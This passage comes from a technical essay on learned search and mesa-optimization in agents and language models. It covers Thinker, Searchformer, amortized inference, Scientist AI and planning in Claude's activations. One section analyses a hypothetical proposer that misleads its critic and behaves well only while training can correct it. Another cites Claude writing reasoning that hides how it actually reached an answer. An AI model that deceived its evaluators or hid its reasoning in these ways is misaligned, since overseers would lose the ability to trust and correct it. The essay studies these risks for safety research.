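The vectors also make it harder to identify the standard the search uses to choose between alternatives. In MuZero, $Q$ is an average of estimated rewards because the programmers defined it that way. An MCTSnet's vectors need not represent reward, as long as they lead to the teacher's moves. The designers built in the exploration of alternatives, but any standard for choosing between them comes from training. Guez and colleagues tested how well the vectors work but did not investigate what they represent.

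### Learning what to imagine

Each simulation in an MCTSnet still has to start at the root and end at a new position. Imagination-based agents treat the world model more like a tool. I2A, the agent that the DRC outperformed in Sokoban, imagines one future for each action and follows a fixed policy after the first step, so its designers largely decided which futures it examines. The Imagination-Based Planner, also from 2017, learns when to imagine and when to act, but its developers tested it only on simple tasks.

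Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, trained a single network to choose both imaginary and real actions in more complex games. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps:

1. The world model starts from the agent's real position.
2. The policy chooses an imaginary action, and the world model predicts the next position, the reward and how well things would go from there.
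3. The policy either continues from the imagined position or resets the model to the real one. A reset is compulsory after five steps in a row.
4. After the 19 imaginary steps, the policy chooses a real action.

The policy receives a summary of what it has imagined so far, including the average and the best return found for each action. The return of an imagined path is its predicted rewards plus the value estimate at its end.

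Chung and colleagues trained the policy with a standard actor-critic method. Such methods compare the reward that follows an action with what a value estimate predicted. If $A$ is the difference, the main part of the policy's loss is roughly

$$-A\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

so actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. Imaginary actions earn no reward of their own. Training favours a way of imagining only if it leads to better real moves. The world model learns separately to predict positions, rewards, values and the policy's actions.

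After 50 million frames of Sokoban, Thinker solved 95 percent of levels, compared with 93 percent for the DRC, 57 percent for Thinker's learning method without the world model, and 21 percent for MuZero. Hamrick and colleagues' version of MuZero did far better after much longer training. Thinker took about seven days to train, while the DRC took two on the same machine.

The search Thinker learned differs from MCTS, which resets whenever it reaches a new position. Thinker tends to follow one plan deeply and often resets when the plan goes badly, such as when an imagined push leaves a box stuck. Chung and colleagues found that MCTS, run with Thinker's world model, needed 1,280 simulations to match what Thinker achieved in 20 steps.

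In other experiments, performance fell sharply when the imaginary actions were random, so the choice of what to imagine matters. Thinker learned well without either the summary of returns or memory, but failed to learn to plan when it lacked both. A network with no record of the futures it has imagined can't compare them. Thinker also failed without the value estimates and the learned policy that comes with the world model, even when it had memory.

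Chung and colleagues also tried paying the policy for imagining well. This "planning reward" was the increase in the best return found so far,

$$c\,\big(g^{\max}_k-g^{\max}_{k-1}\big),$$

where $k$ counts the imaginary steps. They noticed that an agent could collect it repeatedly by standing still and imagining a good plan without ever carrying it out. They therefore kept this reward away from real actions and reduced it to zero over the course of training. Leaving it out made almost no difference to the results.

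Rewarding a policy for imagined returns would favour plans that exploit mistakes in the world model. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that pushing a box through a wall solves the level. A policy rewarded for imagined success would learn to look for that push, while Thinker's policy gets no reward for it when the real box doesn't move.

Thinker passes the first three of the four tests more clearly than any network in the earlier experiments, partly because its comparisons can be observed directly. It is less clear that its objective is its own. The returns it compares come from the trained reward and value predictions, and the policy has learned how to use them. The policy usually picks the action with the best imagined return, but also considers how often it has explored each action. An experimenter could replace the value estimates with ones that favour a different outcome and see whether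 Thinker starts planning for that outcome. If it did, the search's objective would lie mostly in the value function, and the policy would be a learned procedure for pursuing it.

### Training on a record of someone else's search

A transformer can also learn a search from text. In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran A\* on mazes and Sokoban levels and recorded each position as the algorithm added it to its list or explored it, together with $g$ and $h$. They trained a transformer to predict this record, called a trace, followed by the final plan. The loss is the usual one for language models,

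$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\text{puzzle}),$$

where $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of the trace and plan. At this stage training optimizes imitation, dead ends included.

The researchers then trained the model to produce shorter search traces. They sampled 32 traces and plans for each training puzzle and kept the shortest trace if it ended in an optimal plan and was shorter than the original. They trained the model further on this new set and repeated the process twice. The resulting model, Searchformer, produced traces on average 26.8 percent shorter than those of A\* on the puzzles it solved optimally.

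| Training data | Parameters (millions) | Sokoban levels solved optimally (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 45 | 86.8 |
| A\* traces and plans | 45 | 90.8 |
| Three rounds of shorter traces | 45 | 93.7 |
| Plans only | 757 | 92.2 |

Searchformer appears to be a case of training improving on the search that programmers wrote, assuming that its trace is a search and that the model uses the trace to find the plan. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 30×30 mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained some models on correct A\* traces and others on traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace was unrelated to its maze. Both kinds of model solved mazes about equally well, and those trained on swapped traces did better on unfamiliar types of maze. Even the models trained on correct traces often reached the right answer after an invalid trace.

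*Position* (2025) reports that selecting for correct answers with reinforcement learning made models trained on swapped traces more accurate, but the validity of their traces stayed very low. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that trace length had little relation to how much computation the maze required.

The extra tokens may help by giving the network more steps of computation, regardless of their content. Lehnert and colleagues did not train a model on irrelevant traces, so their results can't distinguish this explanation from theirs. Searchformer's shorter traces are therefore weak evidence of a more efficient search. To pass the second test, a trace has to affect the plan. If an experimenter edits the trace to block the best route, the plan should change accordingly.

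A transformer may instead find short paths by using distances in a learned map of the graph. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a network that picks the next step that looks closest to the goal on such a map. This resembles using A\*'s heuristic without keeping its list of alternatives.

There is better evidence that transformers *can* learn a real search. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up to try another. They proved that a two-layer transformer, trained on suitable traces, learns to carry out this search on graphs it has not encountered before. They also proved that a transformer with $k\ge 3$ layers can look

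$$1+2^{k-3}$$

steps ahead when choosing where to go next. That is 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. A network doesn't necessarily need one more layer for each additional step, then, because each layer can join up paths that the previous layer found. However, the proof about deeper networks shows only that suitable weights exist, and the prompt lists every connection in the graph. A chess network has to work out the connections between positions itself.

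*Transformers in the Dark* (2026) uses an arrangement closer to Thinker's. The transformer outputs the next position to visit, and an external program returns that position's value and neighbours. The record can't differ from the actual search, because each new entry is a query the transformer made and the answer it received. Researchers can check whether the model uses these answers when it chooses the next position.

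### Could a proposer mislead its critic?

Once training shapes how an agent comes up with plans, the agent depends on two learned components, a proposer that suggests plans and a critic (usually the value function) that scores them. In an online discussion with Byrnes, a commenter argued that this arrangement could fail even if the reward were right and the critic had learned it accurately. The proposer supplies much of the agent's ability. An optimizer with different goals could arise inside it, become more capable than the critic, and offer plans that score well but serve its own goals. The critic would be scoring these plans with little access to the reasoning behind them.

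Byrnes thought this unlikely. In Byrnes's picture of a brain-like agent, the proposer is part of the world model, and programmers would train it to find accurate models of the world. That search is much narrower than one through all possible programs, and it would be a very inefficient way to build a complete planning agent when the programmers had already supplied a planner and a value function. Byrnes was more worried that those intended parts would work together efficiently towards a bad goal.

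The commenter then suggested a more gradual route. The critic may be simple, while the proposer is good at predicting which plans will succeed. If trusting the proposer's assessments usually led to reward, the critic might learn to defer to them. The agent's long-term plans would then depend on what the proposer believed its goals were.

Byrnes replied that predicting success and judging what is desirable are separate jobs. In a plan to pick the lock on a cabinet and eat the candy inside, the world model predicts whether the lock will open, and the value function only has to rate eating candy. A person could come to value an idea such as "high utility", but only through its connection with past rewards. If they redefined utility as the share of shirts with an odd number of buttons, the idea would stop motivating them. The value function also keeps learning, so it lowers its estimate when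 an expected reward doesn't arrive. The commenter accepted this correction to one version of the argument, but still thought the world model's predictions would do most of the optimizing in long-term planning.

Byrnes's replies are persuasive for the agent Byrnes has in mind, but they apply poorly to most current agents. The proposer in TD-MPC2 is a policy network, which learns to get high scores from the critic instead of to predict the world. Developers also usually stop training before deployment, so the agent no longer learns from a missing reward. Even an agent that keeps learning can't undo a disastrous plan by scoring it lower afterwards.

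A small example with invented numbers separates two problems that are easy to confuse. An agent has 1,000 possible plans, including these four:

| Plan | True value | Critic's score | Value to a proposer with its own objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6.2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4.8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4.2 | 8 |
| D | −10 | 7.0 | 9 |

Suppose the critic is off by 0.2 on every plan except D, no other plan scores above 6, and the proposer with its own objective ranks none of the others as high as C. The critic's average error is then about 0.22. A proposer that picks ten plans at random includes D 1 percent of the time, so the agent usually does reasonably well. But a proposer that has learned to maximize the critic's score will offer D every time. It doesn't need a hidden objective to do this, only skill at finding plans the critic scores highly. The commenter who had corrected Byrnes's definition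 of a good value function made the related point that a critic has to avoid catastrophic mistakes as well as predict well on average.

A proposer with its own objective would also offer D, so the choice of D doesn't show which kind of proposer the agent has. Correcting the critic would show the difference. If D's score drops to −10, the proposer that only seeks high scores switches to A, while the one with its own objective offers C and leaves out A and B. The critic scores C correctly, but the list contains nothing better. An accurate critic therefore isn't enough if the proposer controls the whole list. TD-MPC2's planner has some protection because it adds random action sequences to the policy's suggestions.

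The agent loses 2 points each time the proposer leaves out A, so training on real outcomes would discourage the omission. To avoid being corrected, the proposer would have to offer A while its weights could still change and C afterwards. That requires much more than internal search, including a way to distinguish training from use.

The argument needs training to favour proposals that please the critic. A proposer that steers the agent over many decisions would also need memory, and one that deliberately misleads the critic would need a model of how it scores plans. Current systems meet these conditions unevenly:

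| Proposer | What training favours | Memory between real decisions | Information about the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2's policy network | High scores from the value function | None of its own | Indirect, through training |
| MuZero's policy network | Agreement with the search's visit counts | None of its own | Shares a hidden state with the value function |
| MCTSnet's simulation policy | Agreement with the teacher's moves | Possible if the program keeps part of the tree | No separate critic |
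| Thinker's policy | Real reward | Yes | Receives value estimates at every imaginary step |

TD-MPC2 comes closest on selection pressure and Thinker on the other two conditions. Thinker's training also discourages misleading proposals, since a plan that only looks good earns no real reward. Thinker can learn which plans the critic scores highly without modeling the critic, because it can try a plan in imagination and read the score. This makes overrated plans easy to find, but it puts little pressure on the policy to form a separate representation of the critic. A language model used as a proposer could already have such a representation, since its training text contains many descriptions of how people and programs judge plans.

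## Can a network trained for approximate inference become an optimizer?

An agent plans from an estimate of its present situation. Its sensors miss much of that situation, so an inference network fills in the rest. Finding the best estimate is an optimization problem, so an optimizer could arise in this network even though it only makes estimates and other components choose the actions. The network could rely on shortcuts learned in training, or it could solve the problem afresh in each case.

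### Estimating what the agent can't observe

Suppose a robot has to judge from a blurry camera image $x$ whether a door is open. The state of the door is the hidden state $z$. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief, or posterior:

$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)}.$$

The prior $p(z)$ is the belief before the image arrives. The denominator is difficult to compute because it sums over every hidden state that could have produced the image. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of wet grass. It's fairly easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it's raining, but working back from wet grass to rain is harder because snow, sleet and sprinklers could also have made the grass wet.

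Variational inference replaces this sum with an optimization. It takes a simple belief $q(z)$ and adjusts it to raise a score, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\text{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb E_q[\log p(x\mid z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=\log p(x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first form of the equation, which a program can calculate, gives a higher score to beliefs that explain the image without moving far from the prior. In the second form, $\log p(x)$ doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the score brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

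An encoder amortizes this optimization. Training adjusts its weights to raise the average ELBO over many images, and afterwards it outputs a belief for a new image in one pass. This introduces an amortization gap, the amount by which the encoder's belief scores below the best belief for that image.

For example, suppose the prior probability that the door is open is 50 percent. Image A has a probability of 0.6 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is closed, and for image B these probabilities are reversed. The correct probability that the door is open is then 75 percent given image A and 25 percent given image B. An encoder too small to distinguish the two images must give the same answer for both, and the best shared answer is 50 percent. With that answer, the ELBO for image A is −1.060, which is 0.144 lower than the −0.916 it would be with the correct answer.

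A program can close the gap by working on image A alone. Starting from the encoder's 50 percent, gradient ascent on the log odds with a step size of 2 gives:

| Steps | Belief that the door is open (%) | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 63.4 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 69.1 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 71.7 | 0.003 |

This hand-written loop is an optimizer that searches over beliefs to maximize the ELBO. The encoder was produced by optimization but did not optimize anything itself.

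### Networks that revise their own estimates

Joseph Marino, Yisong Yue and Stephan Mandt combined the two approaches in *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018). Their network takes its current estimate and the gradient of the ELBO, outputs a revised estimate, and repeats this several times. Training teaches the network how to revise, so in the door example it could learn to take larger steps and get close to 75 percent sooner than the fixed rule does.

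This network is an optimizer by design, so it belongs with the deliberate meta-optimization that Hubinger and colleagues set aside. Its objective is also explicit, because the surrounding program calculates the ELBO and supplies the gradient.

*When in Doubt, Think Slow* adds a similar refinement to a trained Dreamer-style agent. Before the agent acts, the refinement adjusts the inferred state to make the imagined future states more coherent. This improved performance in 3D navigation, and agents with less training gained the most.

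Training somewhat favors an ordinary encoder developing a loop like this by itself, since a smaller gap means a lower loss. A recurrent encoder could spread the revisions over time, and a deep one could make a few across its layers. In the known examples in Dreamer-style agents, researchers added the loop.

### Two amortized jobs in Dreamer

DreamerV3 amortizes two different computations. Its encoder amortizes inference, and its policy network, also known as the actor, amortizes planning.

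The encoder's loss contains versions of both ELBO terms. One measures how well the inferred state predicts the image and the reward, and the other measures how far the encoder's belief is from the agent's prediction from memory. The encoder and the world model stay fixed while the policy network trains on imagined trajectories.

Suppose the robot would get more reward if the encoder always represented doors as open, perhaps because the policy network is too cautious. Dreamer's training does not reward the encoder for this, and the errors would make its image predictions worse. In MuZero and TD-MPC2, errors in the value estimates also change the encoder's weights, so the distinction between describing the situation and evaluating it is less clear.

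Dreamer's encoder could still make its inputs easier to predict less directly, because its output affects what the robot does and therefore which images it receives later. A mistake that sent the robot to face a blank wall would make future images very easy to predict. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* discusses the general worry that a predictor might make worse predictions now to make later ones easier. One reply is that the bad predictions produce a gradient against whatever caused them. Training doesn't reward the easier predictions later, so nothing offsets that gradient.

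The reply is convincing for gradient descent on stored data, where the current weights can't change the images they are trained on. It is less convincing if developers train several versions of an agent and keep the one that does best in use, because that choice rewards a version for the consequences of what it does.

### Direct and amortized optimization

The researcher Beren Millidge turned the difference between the loop and the encoder into a general distinction. A direct optimizer works on each problem when it arrives, by looking for the output $y$ with the highest score $S$:

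$$y^*(x)=\arg\max_y S(x,y).$$

An amortized optimizer is a network $f_\phi$ whose weights $\phi$ come from training on many problems with known solutions $y(x)$:

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb E_x\big[\ell\big(f_\phi(x),\,y(x)\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the error. Language models provide an example of each. A developer can generate 100 answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, which is direct optimization. Or the developer can train the language model to produce high-scoring answers at the first attempt, which is amortized. MuZero is a hybrid, because its networks propose and evaluate moves for a direct search.

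Millidge argues that direct and amortized optimizers have different safety properties. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find solutions unlike any it has produced before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its score $S$. An amortized optimizer extends patterns from its training data, so its behaviour should stay closer to what developers have already observed, and its safety depends on the choice of data as well as the reward.

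The main objection is that training could produce a direct optimizer inside an amortized one if solving each problem directly is the best way to output the right answer. Millidge also raised this possibility, but doubted that feed-forward networks were suited to direct optimization. Commenters replied that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires.

The Sokoban experiments support the objection, at least for recurrent networks. The DRC is an amortized policy by Millidge's definition, yet it builds and compares routes for levels it has never encountered. Amortization is therefore a reason to expect stored habits, but it doesn't rule out search.

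### When planning becomes inference

Researchers can also express planning itself as inference. In the framework known as control as inference, which Sergey Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial, a made-up variable $O$ records whether the agent succeeded. Rewards are at most 0, and a higher reward makes success more likely:

$$p(O=1\mid s,a)=e^{r(s,a)}.$$

The agent then infers which actions it probably took, given that it succeeded. A network can amortize this inference, which makes it a policy network.

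Conditioning on success can favor a risky action over one with a higher average reward. Suppose a robot can take a detour, with a reward of −1, or cross a bridge. The bridge holds half the time, for a reward of 0, and otherwise collapses, for a reward of −10. The bridge's average reward is −5, so the detour is better. But the chance of "success" is $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent, for the detour and just over 50 percent for the bridge. If both actions were equally likely beforehand, conditioning on success gives the bridge a probability of 58 percent.

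The belief about the bridge changes too. Given that the robot crossed it and succeeded, the probability that the bridge was sound is over 99.99 percent. This is correct, but before crossing, the robot needs to know how likely the bridge is to be sound without assuming success. The usual remedy is to let the inference change only the actions and hold the beliefs about the world fixed. Each action then gets a weight of $e$ to the power of its average reward, and the probability of taking the bridge falls to 1.8 percent.

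Without this remedy, an inference network trained on the success variable would learn to report that bridges are sound. The reward would bias its estimates even though the network had no search and no goal of its own. Dreamer avoids this by using separate losses. Agents that generate actions by conditioning a single sequence model on a high return are vulnerable to the problem wherever luck affects results.

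### A regression inside a transformer

The best evidence that a network can learn direct optimization to perform inference comes from sequence prediction. Language models can learn a new task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. To find out how this might work, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next element of artificial sequences (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). In the simplest task, a linear rule produces each element from the one before.

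They hypothesized that the network fits a small model $\Phi$ to the sequence as it reads, by reducing the inner loss

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2,$$

and then predicts $\Phi s_t$. They proved that one layer of linear self-attention, a simplified form of the usual attention, can carry out a step of gradient descent on this loss.

The sequence 1, 2, 4 shows how. It contains two examples of the rule: 1 leads to 2, and 2 leads to 4. Starting from $\Phi=0$ with a step size of 0.1, one gradient step gives $\Phi=0.1\times(1\times2+2\times4)=1$, so the prediction after 4 is 4. An attention layer can get the same result without ever writing down $\Phi$. It compares the current element with each earlier input by multiplying them, and uses the results to weight what came next:

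$$0.1\times\big[(4\times1)\times2+(4\times2)\times4\big]=4.$$

Further gradient steps would give 6, then 7, approaching the correct answer of 8. For networks with many layers, von Oswald and colleagues found a faster construction, in which the early layers rescale the current element so that a single step reaches the answer. In this example, the early layers would divide 4 by $1^2+2^2=5$ to get 0.8. One step of size 1 then gives $0.8\times(1\times2+2\times4)=8$.

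These constructions require each token to contain two neighbouring elements, although the network receives elements one at a time. After training, a probe could read the previous element almost perfectly from the first layer's output, as the theory predicted. When the network received only part of the system's state, the probe could read elements from further back.

This finding is weak evidence by itself, because many other algorithms also need to pair up neighbouring elements. Good predictions aren't decisive either. Fitting $\Phi$ by least squares is the statistically best method for the simplest task, so any good predictor will give similar answers. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude from their wider analysis that the trained networks do perform gradient-based learning over several layers, at least on synthetic tasks like these.

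Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) wrote the optimizer by hand in a follow-up paper, *MesaNet*. Each "Mesa" layer solves a regression over all the input so far, giving older input less weight. It uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard procedure for such problems, and can run more steps on sequences that need them. With no steps, the layer reduces to a form of linear attention.

MesaNet language models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters predicted text better than other recent recurrent designs, although transformers remained better at recalling details from the input. The improvement required extra computation. These results show that solving a regression inside the network is useful for language, but not that ordinary language models learn to do it. Programmers supplied MesaNet's solver and the form of its loss, while training determined which inputs and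 targets go into the regression.

### Agents that learn to learn

Recurrent agents can also learn how to learn from rewards. Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents on sets of related tasks in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), as did Yan Duan, John Schulman and colleagues in *RL²* (2016). A typical task is a row of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out, and each new task has different machines. The agent's memory carries over between pulls, and its input includes its last action and reward.

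After training, the researchers froze the agents' weights. In a new task, the agents still tried several machines before settling on one that gave high rewards, so they were learning in their activations. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues described these experiments as the closest machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

A researcher objected in an online discussion that the result provides almost no evidence about internal search. No agent can do well on unknown slot machines unless its choices depend on past rewards, so successful training had to produce an agent that appears to learn. Another participant pointed out that the *RL²* agent also found its way through mazes, and that DeepMind's agent passed a test meant to distinguish planning from habit. But a network that had memorized good responses to each history could behave the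 same way.

A slot machine shows how little such learning may require. If every chance of paying out is equally likely at first, the correct estimate after $w$ wins in $n$ pulls is

$$\frac{w+1}{n+2}.$$

Suppose a network must estimate the win rate of each of several slot machines, and all win rates are equally likely at the start. After three wins in four pulls of one machine, the estimated chance of winning on its next pull is 67 percent. To update its beliefs exactly, the network only needs to count each machine's wins and losses, which doesn't require comparing possible futures.

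In *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-optimal Agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind looked inside such networks. On simple prediction and slot-machine tasks, the trained networks behaved almost like ideal Bayesian agents. The researchers could also approximately translate between the two kinds of agent's internal states, well enough for one to simulate the other. This is good evidence, beyond behaviour alone, that the networks keep track of the right quantities. It doesn't show that they perform a search, because the Bayesian answer to these tasks can be as simple as the formula above.

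### Is a regression loss a goal?

If von Oswald and colleagues' account is right, the gradient descent in their networks is a learned optimizer in a fairly literal sense. It improves an internal model according to an internal loss, and nobody programmed it. The case is weaker under the strict definition, which requires the network to represent its objective explicitly, because attention can follow the gradient of the loss without calculating the loss itself.

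The loss also doesn't count as a goal, because it ranks values of $\Phi$ by how well they fit elements that the network has already received. Changing the world can't lower this error, because those elements are fixed. Performing this regression perfectly would therefore give a network no basis for ranking one future above another.

Meta-reinforcement learning is closer to the worrying case because its inner procedure selects actions. Suppose a lamp always lit up in training when a slot machine paid out. Training might then produce an inner procedure that repeats whatever lit the lamp. In a new casino where the lamps and payouts are unconnected, the agent would quickly become good at lighting lamps. This would be the red-door problem again, except that the mistake is in the standard the agent uses to learn.

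In-context learning matters for safety even if it has no goal of its own, because developers usually test an agent's abilities before release, and an agent that keeps learning in its activations can acquire new ones afterwards.

### An inference machine without goals

Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, relies on this difference between ranking beliefs and ranking outcomes. Its world model generates theories that explain the data. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and outputs the probability of the answer, averaged over the theories. Bengio and colleagues amortize this averaging because fresh sampling for every question would be slow and inaccurate. The world model can generate as many training examples as the available compute allows, so the supply of real data doesn't limit the inference machine's training.

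They describe several ways agency could still emerge. People act on the answers, so a system rewarded in training for long-run accuracy could increase its reward by making the world more predictable. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on it, while a reassuring forecast may keep it open. If either forecast would come true once given, the system effectively chooses the outcome by choosing the forecast. Questions with contradictory assumptions also have no single correct answer, which leaves room for hidden influence. Finally, a theory that fits the data might contain an agent with its own agenda.

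The safeguards correspond to these routes:

- The training objective depends only on a fixed set of data, never on what the answers bring about.
- Questions can refer to an imagined world in which nobody acts on the answer.
- The system rejects contradictory questions and keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- The prior favours short theories. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times less likely, and elaborate plans would need many more.

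The last safeguard applies to the theories, which the system writes out as statements. Gradient descent does not favor short programs as strongly, so an optimizer that arose in the inference network's weights would not incur a 10-bit penalty for its instructions.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety paper takes up this case. It groups possible predictors into bands with similar training loss and proves that

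$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't estimate real ones.

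They argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect $C$ to be modest because no training signal rewards the consequences of a prediction. The bound allows the predictor to contain an optimizer. For example, a network that fitted small regressions in its activations would be harmless as long as its answers were honest.

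The estimate of $R$ is the weakest part of the argument. Many coordinated mistakes are extremely unlikely if each is a separate accident, but a single inner optimizer could produce all of them. The paper allows for something like this, noting that harmful errors could be far less rare if they lie along directions that barely affect the loss. It also proposes comparing predictors with equal loss to test whether gradients or other quantities available to the training process can identify the ones with a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour.

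### Does using the answers bring the agent back?

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic argued that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The critic's example was a network that classifies chess moves by quality, which becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. A defender replied that agency is a matter of degree and depends mostly on training. In the defender's view, a system selected during training for its effect on a company's share price over several years is almost certain to be a powerful agent, while one scored only on its immediate outputs is much less likely to be.

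The reply seems right about where hidden goals are likely to come from, but the chess example still shows that someone can build an agent that gets most of its skill from an honest component. Similarly, *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might truthfully list steps that include building an agent. The essay also argues that a system can't learn causes without acting on the world. A commenter answered that it could get a long way by assuming that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly.

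Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that such a filter can't reliably catch every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful system, and asks why anyone would still need the untrusted system if the filter has to be equally capable. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as one layer of protection that complements checks on the whole system.

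Bengio now plans to build an agent from the predictor. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he described asking the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choosing actions on that basis. This avoids the optimism of conditioning on success, because an honest predictor would give the bridge a 50% chance of holding.

But choosing the action with the best answer is a search, and like any planner with a learned critic, it will favour actions that the predictor overrates. Bengio and colleagues call plans that work only in an overconfident world model "false treasures". Their remedy is to consider many theories, so that the predictor is suitably uncertain about unfamiliar actions. This should make large overestimates rarer, but the search would still favour any actions that remain overrated.

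## Do language models plan internally when they serve as an agent's components?

Developers already use ordinary language models to build agents much like the one Bengio proposes. In these agents, a hand-written program runs the search, and a single network can propose the actions, predict their results and score them.

### One network in three roles

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced a system of this kind, called RAP, which plans by Monte Carlo tree search. When the search reaches a leaf of its tree, the program describes the situation to the language model and asks for several possible actions, such as subquestions to answer next in a maths problem. The program then prompts the same model to act as a world model and predict the state that follows each action. Each state is text, so the program can return to an earlier one by putting that text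 in the prompt again.

Another prompt can turn the model into a value function. For example, the program might ask the model whether a state is a good step towards the goal and use the probability of "yes" as the state's score. The search then averages that score into the value estimates of the branches that led to the state, as MuZero's search does.

To choose a branch, such systems often use UCT, an older formula than MuZero's PUCT. In *SYMPHONY* (2026), which combines several different language models, the search follows the option with the highest

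$$\bar Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{N}},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the option's average score, $N$ its number of visits, and $n$ the visits to the state above it. This formula contains no prior. The proposer influences the search by deciding which actions are in the tree at all.

This example of one decision uses invented numbers and $c=1$. A red block sits on a blue block, with a yellow block beside them on the table, and the robot has to put the blue block on the yellow one. The model proposes two actions: A, put the red block on the table, and B, put the red block on the yellow block.

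| Visit | Branch | State the model predicts | Score | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | All three blocks on the table | 0.5 | 0.50 | |
| 2 | B | Red on yellow, blue free | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | B | Blue on red, red on yellow | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | A | Blue on yellow | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

After two visits, B leads A by 1.43 to 1.33, so the search explores B further and finds a dead end. A then leads by 1.55 to 1.14, and the search finds the solution on the next visit. The robot puts the red block on the table.

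Suppose that on the third visit the model had predicted that the blue block could go directly onto the yellow one, failing to account for the red block already on top of it. The same model might well have scored this impossible state 1.0, and B would then have finished ahead, 0.80 to 0.75. Using one network as both predictor and evaluator makes it more likely that the prediction and the evaluation share an error. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative with a separate value model, which developers make by adding a few layers to a pretrained language model so that it outputs a number between −1 and 1.

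In an agent built from one model, the components differ only in their prompts. A learned optimizer in the weights could affect the proposals, the predictions and the scores, and a proposer that exploited its critic would already have that critic in its own weights. The network's base objective also has little to do with the tree search. Developers first trained it to predict the next token and then to give good answers, and in the simplest case never trained it on the results of the search.

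### Plans in text and plans in activations

Anyone running RAP can read its plans, because every action and state in the tree is text. They can also read chain-of-thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers.

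But a model may have settled on an answer before it writes anything. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem with a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it. The written steps looked as if Claude had used them to reach the answer, so researchers have to look at the activations to find planning of this kind.

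### Rabbit, habit and green

The best-known example comes from poetry. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected to show that the model writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

The researchers had trained a simplified replacement for parts of the network, much like the one Lin and colleagues later trained for Leela. On the line break before the second line, they found active features for the sound of "grab it", which activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons.

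They then changed the plan by suppressing "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they injected "green", a word from another poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Injecting "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems produced a line ending in the injected word 70 percent of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only when applied at the line break.

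The model therefore looks ahead, representing a word several steps in advance and using it to choose the words in between. It is less certain how often the model does this. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, but their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so either the model often improvises or the method misses some plans.

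### Information that the model doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same mechanism in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes worked better than probes trained on activations one word later. In Gemma-3, the advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. On ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

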